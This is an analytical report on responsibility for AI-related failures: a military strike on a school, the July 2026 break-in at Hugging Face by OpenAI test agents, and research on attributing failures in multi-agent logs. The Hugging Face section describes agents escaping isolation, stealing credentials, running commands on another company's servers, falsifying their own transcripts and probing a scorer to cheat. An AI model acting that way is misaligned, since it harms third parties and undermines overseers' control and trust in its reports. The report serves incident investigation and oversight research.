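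A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as its workforce was "spread thin". Faster software does not stop planners from assuming that someone else has verified a target, and it lets a command act on more unverified database entries in a day.

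### Command responsibility

Commanders answer for their own orders. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, they can also answer for crimes their subordinates commit. A prosecutor generally has to prove that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Courts differ on how much a commander should have known.

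On the public evidence, the doctrine is hard to apply to Minab because it requires a crime by a subordinate. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) notes that deliberately attacking a school would probably be a war crime. Nothing public suggests that the people who approved or launched this strike knew the building was a school. An honest mistake usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires, although some lawyers think recklessness can be enough. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes that the answer depends heavily on the circumstances of the attack.

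The strike could be unlawful even if no individual committed a crime, because a state can still breach its duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Cooper told Congress that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That would matter if a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. It matters much less if the school building itself was labelled as military, as the preliminary findings indicate, because being next to a naval base does not make a school a lawful target.

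What counts as feasible depends on the time available, and a commander will say there was very little. But the senators' letter says the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If CNN's sources are right that commanders approved targets despite warnings, the question is mainly about those commanders' own decisions, and holding them responsible would not require a doctrine about subordinates' actions.

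Armed forces also use command responsibility in a broader, everyday sense, in which commanders answer for whatever their units do or fail to do. A service can relieve an officer on that basis without proving a crime. This works well when the failure is inside the unit, but in the Minab case part of the failure was probably in the DIA, whose analysts and databases Cooper does not control. If a commander is held responsible for the whole failure, the agency that supplied the wrong label may not be held accountable, and neither may a company that supplied faulty targeting software.

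### The claimed responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. Their makers can't fully predict their behaviour and their operators can't fully control it, so it is unfair to hold either responsible, and a machine can't take responsibility itself. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

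The known facts about Minab don't show such a gap. Nobody has reported a learning system that behaved unpredictably. Instead, people reportedly failed in ordinary duties: an agency did not correct an entry, reviewers did not catch the error, and commanders did not wait for an update. Responsibility may be spread across too many people, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. Each person can say with some justification that someone else should have stopped the strike, and a list of small faults can seem out of proportion to the deaths of 120 children.

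Many hands can produce the same practical result as a gap if nobody is punished and nothing changes, but the remedy is different. Investigators can divide responsibility among many people once they know what each of them did, and the institution can answer for how it arranged their work. The obstacle at Minab is that the military has kept the evidence to itself. Trump has said he doubts anyone will ever be able to say what happened, but according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026), one of CNN's sources said military officials knew within days.

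Matthias's argument would become relevant if the inquiry found, for instance, that a language model had summarised the site's file and left out the analyst's note, without anyone choosing to omit it. A critic could reply that officers know such models sometimes drop things, so whoever decided to rely on the summary without a check would be responsible for taking that risk. It would be harder to say this of a junior officer who had no choice of software and no access to the original file.

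### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, typically after having had little control over what went wrong. This protects the reputation of the technology and the institution behind it. A car's crumple zone does the reverse, absorbing some of the force of a crash to protect the driver.

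The people who launched the missiles at Minab were closest to the strike, and they presumably had no reason to doubt the coordinates they received. Officers had created those coordinates earlier, and analysts had reviewed the site. An inquiry that ended by disciplining one of those analysts would closely fit Elish's idea. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, though Tenet had told Congress that the whole database effort was understaffed.

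So far, public blame has not fallen on the nearest operator. Albergotti's sources point to the thousands of people who build target lists, a group too large to absorb blame as an individual would. CNN's sources point to senior commanders. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone. The operator could still become a moral crumple zone, but the public accounts do not show that this has happened.

Operators who ignored a clear warning can also use this idea to blame the system for their own failure. A fair test is what the person knew and could have done. A senior commander who was told that the data was old, and had the authority to wait, is not a crumple zone, but a reviewer with 300 targets, an hour left and a screen without dates might be. To tell the difference, investigators need to know exactly what information each person had at the time.

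### Records that would settle the software's role

To establish that, the inquiry would need records from the systems as well as interviews. Officers may misremember which of several hundred targets they examined, and few could describe how Maven ranked a list.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Edit history of the building's database entry, with timestamps | When the military label dates from, and who last confirmed it |
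| Access log for the 2019 note | Whether anyone who could correct the entry ever opened it |
| Transfer log between the DIA, Central Command and Maven | Whether a newer entry existed but failed to arrive |
| A copy of each screen as officers saw it | Whether the warning and the age of the data appeared at approval |
| Maven's version and settings, and the version of any language model | Whether investigators can repeat the same search or ranking |
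| The software's inputs and outputs for this target | Whether AI found, ranked or summarised it, or did nothing |
| Review log, with names, times and images opened | Who checked the building, against which picture and for how long |
| Record of each override | Who set aside the warning, and for what reason |

The evidence that AI had no part would be close to decisive if the edit history showed no changes since 2013, the target had gone onto the list years before Maven had a language model, and the outputs did not mention the building. If the outputs instead included the school near the top of a recommended list, with no date beside it, people would still have made the first mistake, but the software would have helped carry it through to a launch.

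An empty override log could mean that nobody overrode a warning, that no warning appeared, or that the software didn't record overrides. To tell which, investigators also need a record of what the screens showed and the software's settings from that day.

If technicians have since changed Maven's ranking or its display, testing the current version could lead investigators to the wrong conclusion about the version used in the strike. To prevent this, Central Command would have had to preserve a copy of the system within days of the strike, at the busiest point of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, so it had reason to preserve a copy. No public account mentions whether it did.

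## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: tracing actions among many agents

The military has published none of the records needed to determine what part software played at Minab. Much more is public about a civilian incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. A US Army official called the break-in a "reality check" for the Army's own agents. The case is useful for defence because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have all published detailed accounts of it.

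OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents got past that isolation and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. They then ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

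OpenAI then invited in two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI set the period under review, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. Their work is the best account of the agents, but the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

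### From network records to individual agents

Hugging Face first detected the break-in through unusual signals in its security data. While shutting the intruders out, its staff recovered logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over as a base, and matched the commands in them with records from Hugging Face's own machines. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

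Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613, including 7,677 on 11 July. These totals include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed.

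The records showed what the intruders had done but not who they were. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after staff followed up its own alarms and found an outside storage account that the agents had used. The files there included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Many people could have had a stolen credential, but the three matches together were strong evidence that the companies were investigating the same incident.

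Only OpenAI held the records needed to trace the actions beyond the company to individual agents. In its timeline, Hugging Face refers to the attacker as "the agent", in the singular, and many of the commands had come through the same outside server. Until early July, many research agents at OpenAI had shared one credential for the service that hosted the message board, a practice the six cyber agencies warn against. On the board, agents used names they had made up, and any agent could post under any name.

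On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message was signed with the same key as an earlier one, but it did not show which run of which model held the key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

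Wijk and colleagues therefore traced messages through about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. In a random sample of 100 messages, AI tools traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. That is impressive given that the agents had no reliable names. But with one miss in 100, up to about 5% of all messages, or some 3,000, could have authors outside the dataset.

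On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain about 30% of the relevant activity. They did not learn that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions until their third visit, when they had the larger set. At least 96 of those transcripts, or about 7%, showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but a more careful one might have escaped notice.

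The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the date or received a dated reply. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. These estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to tell which of two agents discovered something first.

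### What the logs prove and what investigators inferred

The main findings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders ran commands on Hugging Face's machines | Hugging Face's logs and those from the outside server | Two sets of records agree |
| The intruders were OpenAI's agents | Matching credentials, storage account and server name, then OpenAI's transcripts | Both companies' records agree |
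| About 1,200 agents used the message board | The board's contents and a text search of transcripts | Direct records, with small gaps |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's classification of the transcripts | An estimate |
| Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked | The agents' written reasoning, classified by an AI model | An inference |

The agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, which a model produces while working out what to do next, changed the investigators' view of the motive. Hugging Face had the commands but not the reasoning, and concluded that the attacker wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But the agents' reasoning showed that they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for information about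 the scorer.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Either motive could explain the same downloads, so Hugging Face could hardly have told the two motives apart.

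The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that read transcripts. An agent could have passed by just submitting the answer. An investigator who had only the test's code and the network logs would have found it very hard to explain why agents worked so hard to disguise their cheating.

The reasoning is weaker evidence than the logs, because a model may leave out or misdescribe what led to its choice. Another problem is that the investigators' classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had little choice but to use AI, because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, but researchers are still measuring how well automated log analysis works. A military inquiry with more time should at least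 repeat the classification with an unrelated model.

Some of the written reasoning is useful whatever the agents' motives were. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which makes it hard to argue that the agents had just misunderstood the limits of their instructions. Only three to six agents in the whole dataset considered alerting a person, and none did.

### Many copies and one break-in

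The break-in took several agents, each using what others had posted. This makes it harder for investigators to name one responsible agent than it usually is to name the person behind a human break-in.

| Date | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | PHASEONE10841 | Asked the board for Hugging Face credentials |
| 10 July | 38148c | Found working credentials and posted them |
| 11 July, early morning | 38148c | Found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server |
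| 11 July, morning | CURRENT | Reproduced the method and posted it for others |
| 11 July, morning | MARB051 | Raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, then coordinated other agents |

JAN183411 moved the attack from reading files to running commands, which makes it the obvious candidate for "the responsible agent". But OpenAI reports that an agent had already confirmed that the method would work but had not used it. If JAN183411 had stopped, another agent would probably have taken the same step within hours.

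Removing one of many agents barely changes the chance that at least one finds a way in. If 500 agents each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. With 499 agents, it is still about 99.3%, but with only ten it falls to about 10%. Copies of one model are not really independent, so the true figures would differ. Still, the decision to run so many agents at once mattered far more than what any one of them did, and the message board let a single success spread to all the others.

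It is even unclear where one agent ends and another begins. PHASEONE10841, which had started the main message board, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor and went on to direct much of the cheating research. They were separate runs, but the second took over the first's plan and knowledge. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems.

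The single run is still the most practical unit for an investigation, because it has a beginning, an end and its own transcript. Investigators also need a record of which notes and tools each run took from other runs. They can then work out which credentials a run accessed and which systems need cleaning, even if it makes little sense to blame the run itself.

Copies of one model can also behave differently. One agent read about the attack, called it malicious in its reasoning and did not take part. Agent 38148c, which had supplied the credentials and the first way in, later vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered that social engineering. Testing a single copy could therefore have given a misleading picture of the model.

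### The model, the evaluation and the company

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other skills. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These shares do not show that the internal model was more inclined to attack. If OpenAI had run 19 copies of it for every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the split would have been the same even if both models were equally likely to attack.

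The internal model's training is better evidence. OpenAI reports that it trained the model while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet, so the model may have learned to look for both. To test this, researchers would have to run the model again under different conditions. OpenAI stopped all use of it on 25 July, which was sensible containment, but outside investigators then could not query the model that had done most of the damage.

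The evaluation's design also contributed. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one another while searching. Agents can face impossible tasks outside hacking tests too. In May, an OpenAI agent with a spreadsheet task tried to get around its isolation because it could not open some linked files. A military supply agent could face the same situation whenever a depot's server is offline.

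OpenAI chose the evaluation, the number of agents and the safeguards, and it had warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service behind the board. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

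OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the importance of the message board, and it accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Management is the most useful level at which to assign responsibility, because an agent cannot answer for what it did and a model cannot decide to postpone an evaluation. OpenAI's managers could have kept the tests closed until they understood what their staff had found, even without knowing which agent would break in.

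### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company.

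This theory avoids the problem of the responsible agent. In law, foreseeability generally concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. California would only have to show that agents with this record might well break into someone else's systems, not that OpenAI could have predicted what JAN183411 did.

The events of May and June are probably the state's best evidence. In May, agents in other OpenAI workloads had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository on the platform, a much smaller intrusion against the same company. The value of this evidence depends heavily on when OpenAI's staff learned of the intrusion. If investigators only pieced it together in August, it does not show what managers could foresee in early July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July avoid this problem because people dealt with them at the time.

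OpenAI replied that it is working to address misaligned behaviour in its models and that the lawsuit targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). There is some support for the claim that other labs share the problem. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on cyber evaluations, in 8–14% of cases, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

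But a common problem is easier to foresee than a rare one. OpenAI could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, which American courts treat as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of reasonable care. Bonta has described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". The others help his case only to the extent that they happened before July and OpenAI knew about them.

The lawsuit was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court appears to have ruled on its claims. A criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the access when it meant to keep its agents contained. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the break-in with the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. Unlike OpenAI, the worm's author deliberately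 released a program built to enter other people's computers.

### The same break-in on a military network

Suppose an army tests network-attack agents on a classified system, and some of them escape and break into a foreign port authority. The port's staff would start where Hugging Face did, with odd signals and some logs from an outside server. The companies solved the case on 20 July by comparing credentials. The army might not be able to do this, because confirming that it holds the port's credentials would reveal a secret programme. Outside researchers would need security clearances to study the transcripts, and the army would have stronger reasons than OpenAI had to redact what the researchers wrote.

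The victim would also be less likely to win in court. People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. Congress has allowed many negligence claims, but not those that arise in a foreign country, are based on officials' policy judgments or come from combat activities in wartime. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that contains state secrets. A state attorney general probably couldn't get a court to order changes to how the Army tests its agents. Pressure to change the tests would have to come from Congress, inspectors general or the chain of command.

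The port could try suing the contractors. American courts protect a military supplier that followed reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warned the government of dangers it did not know about. It is unclear how that rule, which came from a case about a helicopter, would apply to an agent that chooses its own steps, because no specification lists those steps. A contractor could argue that the Army set the task and switched off the safeguards, while the Army could blame the agent's training.

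Contractors also make it harder to trace the cause of an incident. At Hugging Face, the evidence was spread among the two main companies, a storage platform and the owner of the outside server. A military system might also involve a model developer, a cloud provider and a firm that connects the agents to their tools. Unless contracts require these companies to keep records and give them to investigators, the only copy of a transcript may be lost when a supplier resets its machines.

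The greatest danger is that the victim mistakes the break-in for a deliberate attack. Schneier suggests that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have become an international crisis. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own role only a week later. A government in Hugging Face's position would have had to decide during that week whether to retaliate, before anyone had admitted responsibility and perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

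An admission might not ease tensions either, because a state that had ordered the attack would also say that its agents had acted without orders. The most convincing evidence would be the transcripts, in which the agents discuss scorers and impossible tasks, but releasing them would show the other side how the army's agents work and which software flaws they can exploit. An army that runs such tests should therefore decide beforehand what it would release and to whom, since a week of arguing over classification could give the other side enough time to respond.

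## Experiments on finding the faulty agent or step from logs

The outside investigators at OpenAI relied on AI models to read transcripts that were far too long for people to read. Researchers have been testing a simpler version of that job, which they call automated failure attribution. A model receives the log of a run in which several agents failed at a task, and it must name the agent that caused the failure and the step where the run went wrong. The published tests use civilian tasks such as web research, programming and travel planning, so the scores may not carry over to military logs.

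### The Who&When study

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task and a set of test cases called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs come from teams of agents that software assembled automatically, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. In every run, human experts marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this by reading the log, without rerunning the task, and labelled the runs over several rounds until they agreed.

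Zhang's team tried three ways of having a language model read a log. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds an error, or decide which half contains the error and repeat the process with that half. For a log of 50 steps, the model reads 50 steps in a single pass and about 100 with repeated halving. Going step by step can require reading 1,275 steps if the error is at the end and the model rereads everything so far each time.

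The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The first score is less impressive given that guessing would find the right agent roughly a quarter of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it evidently often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

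### Results from 2026

Later methods have beaten those scores. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* named the right agent in about 77% of the Who&When runs and found the right step in 52% of the automatically assembled runs and 29% of the hand-designed ones. In October, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reported beating the previous best step scores by 4.4 and 3.45 points in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. A gain of 3.45 points on 58 runs is only two more correct answers, so Who&When is now too small to separate the best methods.

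Researchers have since built other benchmarks, and the results vary widely among them.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | Agent about 77%, step 29% to 52%, with small gains since |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Not given | Agent 67%, step 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | Agent 51%, step 24% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | Nearly perfect on runs with a single agent |

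The 24% score in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant figure for armed forces, whose agents may work for days. In half of the benchmark's runs, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive error. The score comes from one fairly small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one might do better. But with five older methods, the same model scored between 30% and 36% on Who&When and between 3% and 13% on *LongRCA Bench*'s longer logs. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

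*Who&When Pro* is much larger because its developers made the failures themselves. They replayed the start of a successful run exactly, then injected an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the decisive step is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because models already get nearly all of them right.

Some of that success comes from clues that the injection leaves. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that examines each step without comparing it with any other. Given the agents' written reasoning, it found the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems. In one of these systems, the reasoning also stopped at the injected error, leaving a gap. Models they trained on that system's labels found at least 99.7% of errors, but accuracy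 fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when they filled the gap with ordinary-looking reasoning. The models had learned to find the gap, which a real failure would not have.

Simple shortcuts can also locate naturally occurring failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. They recommend reporting how far a method beats such a rule, because a method that scores 70% could still be less accurate than a rule that doesn't require reading the log.

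### Disagreement over the right answer

People often disagree about which step was faulty. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later reviewed the disagreements, but when a method scores 24% against the final labels, some of the choices counted as errors may still be reasonable.

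*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer to which step caused a failure. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and only one expert marked 56.1% of them. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it started by writing code. The researchers therefore advise running several different models and ranking the steps by how many models select them.

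Some of the disagreement comes from how fault is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is at fault because its error came earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built TraceElephant, blame the checker in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. The rule can also be built into the software, as in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which instructs the model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. An armed force that buys such a tool should find out which rule it applies before using its output in an inquiry.

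Broader questions about a failure are easier to answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested a model that could run code while it sorted programming agents' failures into broad causes, including defects in the task. The model's agreement with people was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people's agreement with each other was 0.93. Investigators may get more reliable help from a model if they ask whether the agent or its data was at fault before they ask which step was.

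### Reading, replaying and tracing

Having a model read the log needs the fewest resources of any method, requiring only the log and as few as one request. Its main weakness is that the model's answer is untested, and a fluent explanation that blames the wrong step can look as good as a correct one.

Replay tests an explanation of a failure by changing something and running the task again. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 failures that happened repeatedly, averaging 66 steps each. A second model read each log and proposed one replacement action at one step. Software then restored the exact state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue. It did this five times with the replacement and five times with the original action as a control.

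The control is essential because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without a fix. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% succeeded. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over its control, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

Each proposal therefore requires ten partial runs. Testing one correction at every step of a 66-step log would take 660, and the investigator would still have to think of the right correction for each step. *AgenTracer* does some of this work in advance, using replays and injected errors to train a small model that then only has to read each new log. That could save a lot of computing, but Xu and Gao's results are a reason to test such a model on failures that nobody injected.

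The main weakness of replay is that it shows where someone could have prevented a failure, which may not be where the failure began. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries, and its final email was incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, which raised the success rate from one run in five to four or five in five. Two others made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised the rate from zero runs in five to three. Because both corrections raised the success rate, the replay did not identify a single faulty step.

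In tracing, the investigator instead starts with the wrong result and works backwards through the steps that supplied its contents. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, show the main weakness of this method with a question about which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer leads back to the program, even though the agent made the mistake.

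Guo and colleagues therefore also have a model check whether each agent used its source correctly. Tracing alone gave mixed results, but adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The amount of computation depends on how many hand-overs the model examines. A 66-step log has 2,145 pairs of steps, but checking at most two likely sources for each step leaves 129 or fewer pairs to examine.

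Ordinary logs rarely record which text an agent used, so a model has to guess this too. CaMeL's interpreter labels each result with its sources, so it would record many of these links while the agents worked. Armed forces that adopt such labels to stop prompt injection would also make later tracing more reliable.

It makes sense to combine the methods, using reading or tracing to find a few suspects and replay to test them. Chen and colleagues did this and raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. Liao and colleagues also ask whether correcting a suspect step would have made the run succeed, but they have a model predict the answer. This avoids the work of replaying the run but leaves the suspect step untested.

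### A supply run with two faulty agents

In a hypothetical supply run, a retrieval agent looks up a part number and a checking agent compares it with the vehicle's records before the order goes out. The run fails 80% of the time. If engineers correct only the retrieval agent, the failure rate falls to 10%, and if they correct only the checking agent, it falls to 30%. These reductions of 70 and 50 percentage points add up to 120, which is more than the original 80.

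The total exceeds 80 because some failures happen only when both agents make an error: the retrieval agent finds an obsolete part number, and the checking agent fails to notice. Correcting either agent would prevent such a failure, so it counts towards both effects. If a correction never makes a successful run fail, the figures limit how the 80 failures in 100 runs can be divided by cause.

| What would prevent the failure | Fewest possible overlaps | Most possible overlaps |
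|---|---|---|
| Correcting only the retrieval agent | 30 | 20 |
| Correcting only the checking agent | 10 | 0 |
| Correcting either agent | 40 | 50 |
| Neither correction alone | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

In at least half of the failed runs, either correction would have prevented the failure, so it makes no sense to ask which agent was the single cause. The log might show that the retrieval agent made the first mistake, but the brigade used a checking agent because it expected such mistakes.

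Suppose that correcting both agents removes all the failures. If engineers correct the retrieval agent first, the retrieval agent accounts for 70 points and the checking agent for the last 10. In the opposite order, the checking agent accounts for 50 and the retrieval agent for 30. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the two orders and gives the retrieval agent 50 points and the checking agent 30, which add up to 80. Canale and Soulis note that an earlier replay method, Causal Agent Replay, divides credit between interacting steps in this way.

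These shares are useful for deciding what to repair, but they do not measure blame. Correcting the retrieval agent is worth 70 points when the checker is poor and only 30 when it is good, although the retrieval agent makes the same mistakes in both cases.

Comparing versions also requires enough runs. If each version runs 20 times, failure rates of 10% and 30% mean two failures and six, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) likewise warns that one pair of continuations cannot establish what a single action contributed.

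### When each error is enough

Now suppose the retrieval agent orders the batteries from an empty depot, and the transport agent books a road that the army has closed. Either mistake is enough to make the delivery late. If the investigator corrects only one, the delivery still fails, because the truck either meets the closed road or arrives on time with no batteries.

The usual "but for" test counts an error as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. Here, the delivery is still late in a replay that corrects only one of the two errors, so neither counts as a cause under this test. Yet correcting both prevents the failure. An investigator who tests one correction at a time could wrongly conclude that neither agent contributed to the delay.

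The remedy is to test combinations of steps, but the number of runs grows quickly. Testing every pair in a 66-step log, at ten partial runs per pair, would take 21,450 partial runs. If reading and tracing first narrow the log to five suspect steps, testing all ten pairs takes only 100, though the narrowing could miss one of the two errors. A lawyer or philosopher might also ask whether each error belonged to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the failure. By that test, both agents contributed.

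Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed customer-service runs to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. A supply agent that gives up when a depot's server is offline would fail in the same way, and naming its last step as the cause would do little to explain why it stopped.

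### What a replay requires

Many logs record what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, such a log is not enough to find the cause of the failure reliably. Their benchmark records the task, each agent's instructions and tools, the system's code, everything each agent received and produced, and, where available, the arguments and results of tool calls. When they withheld the agents' inputs, accuracy in finding the faulty step fell from 30% to 19%.

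A replay needs a complete log, the same version of each model and the same settings, including how random the model's word choices are. Outside systems must also return to their earlier state. Canale and Soulis's software repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result matches the recorded one byte for byte before it changes anything.

Stored tool results are sufficient only up to the changed step. After that, a corrected supply agent may request something the original never did, such as the stock at a second depot, and the log will not contain the result. The investigator therefore needs a working copy of the depot's database from that day. When no copy exists, a less demanding alternative is the method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which keeps the log fixed up to one decision, changes part of what the model reads, and samples only that decision many times. This can show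 that a planted line changed the agent's choice, but not whether the batteries would have arrived without it.

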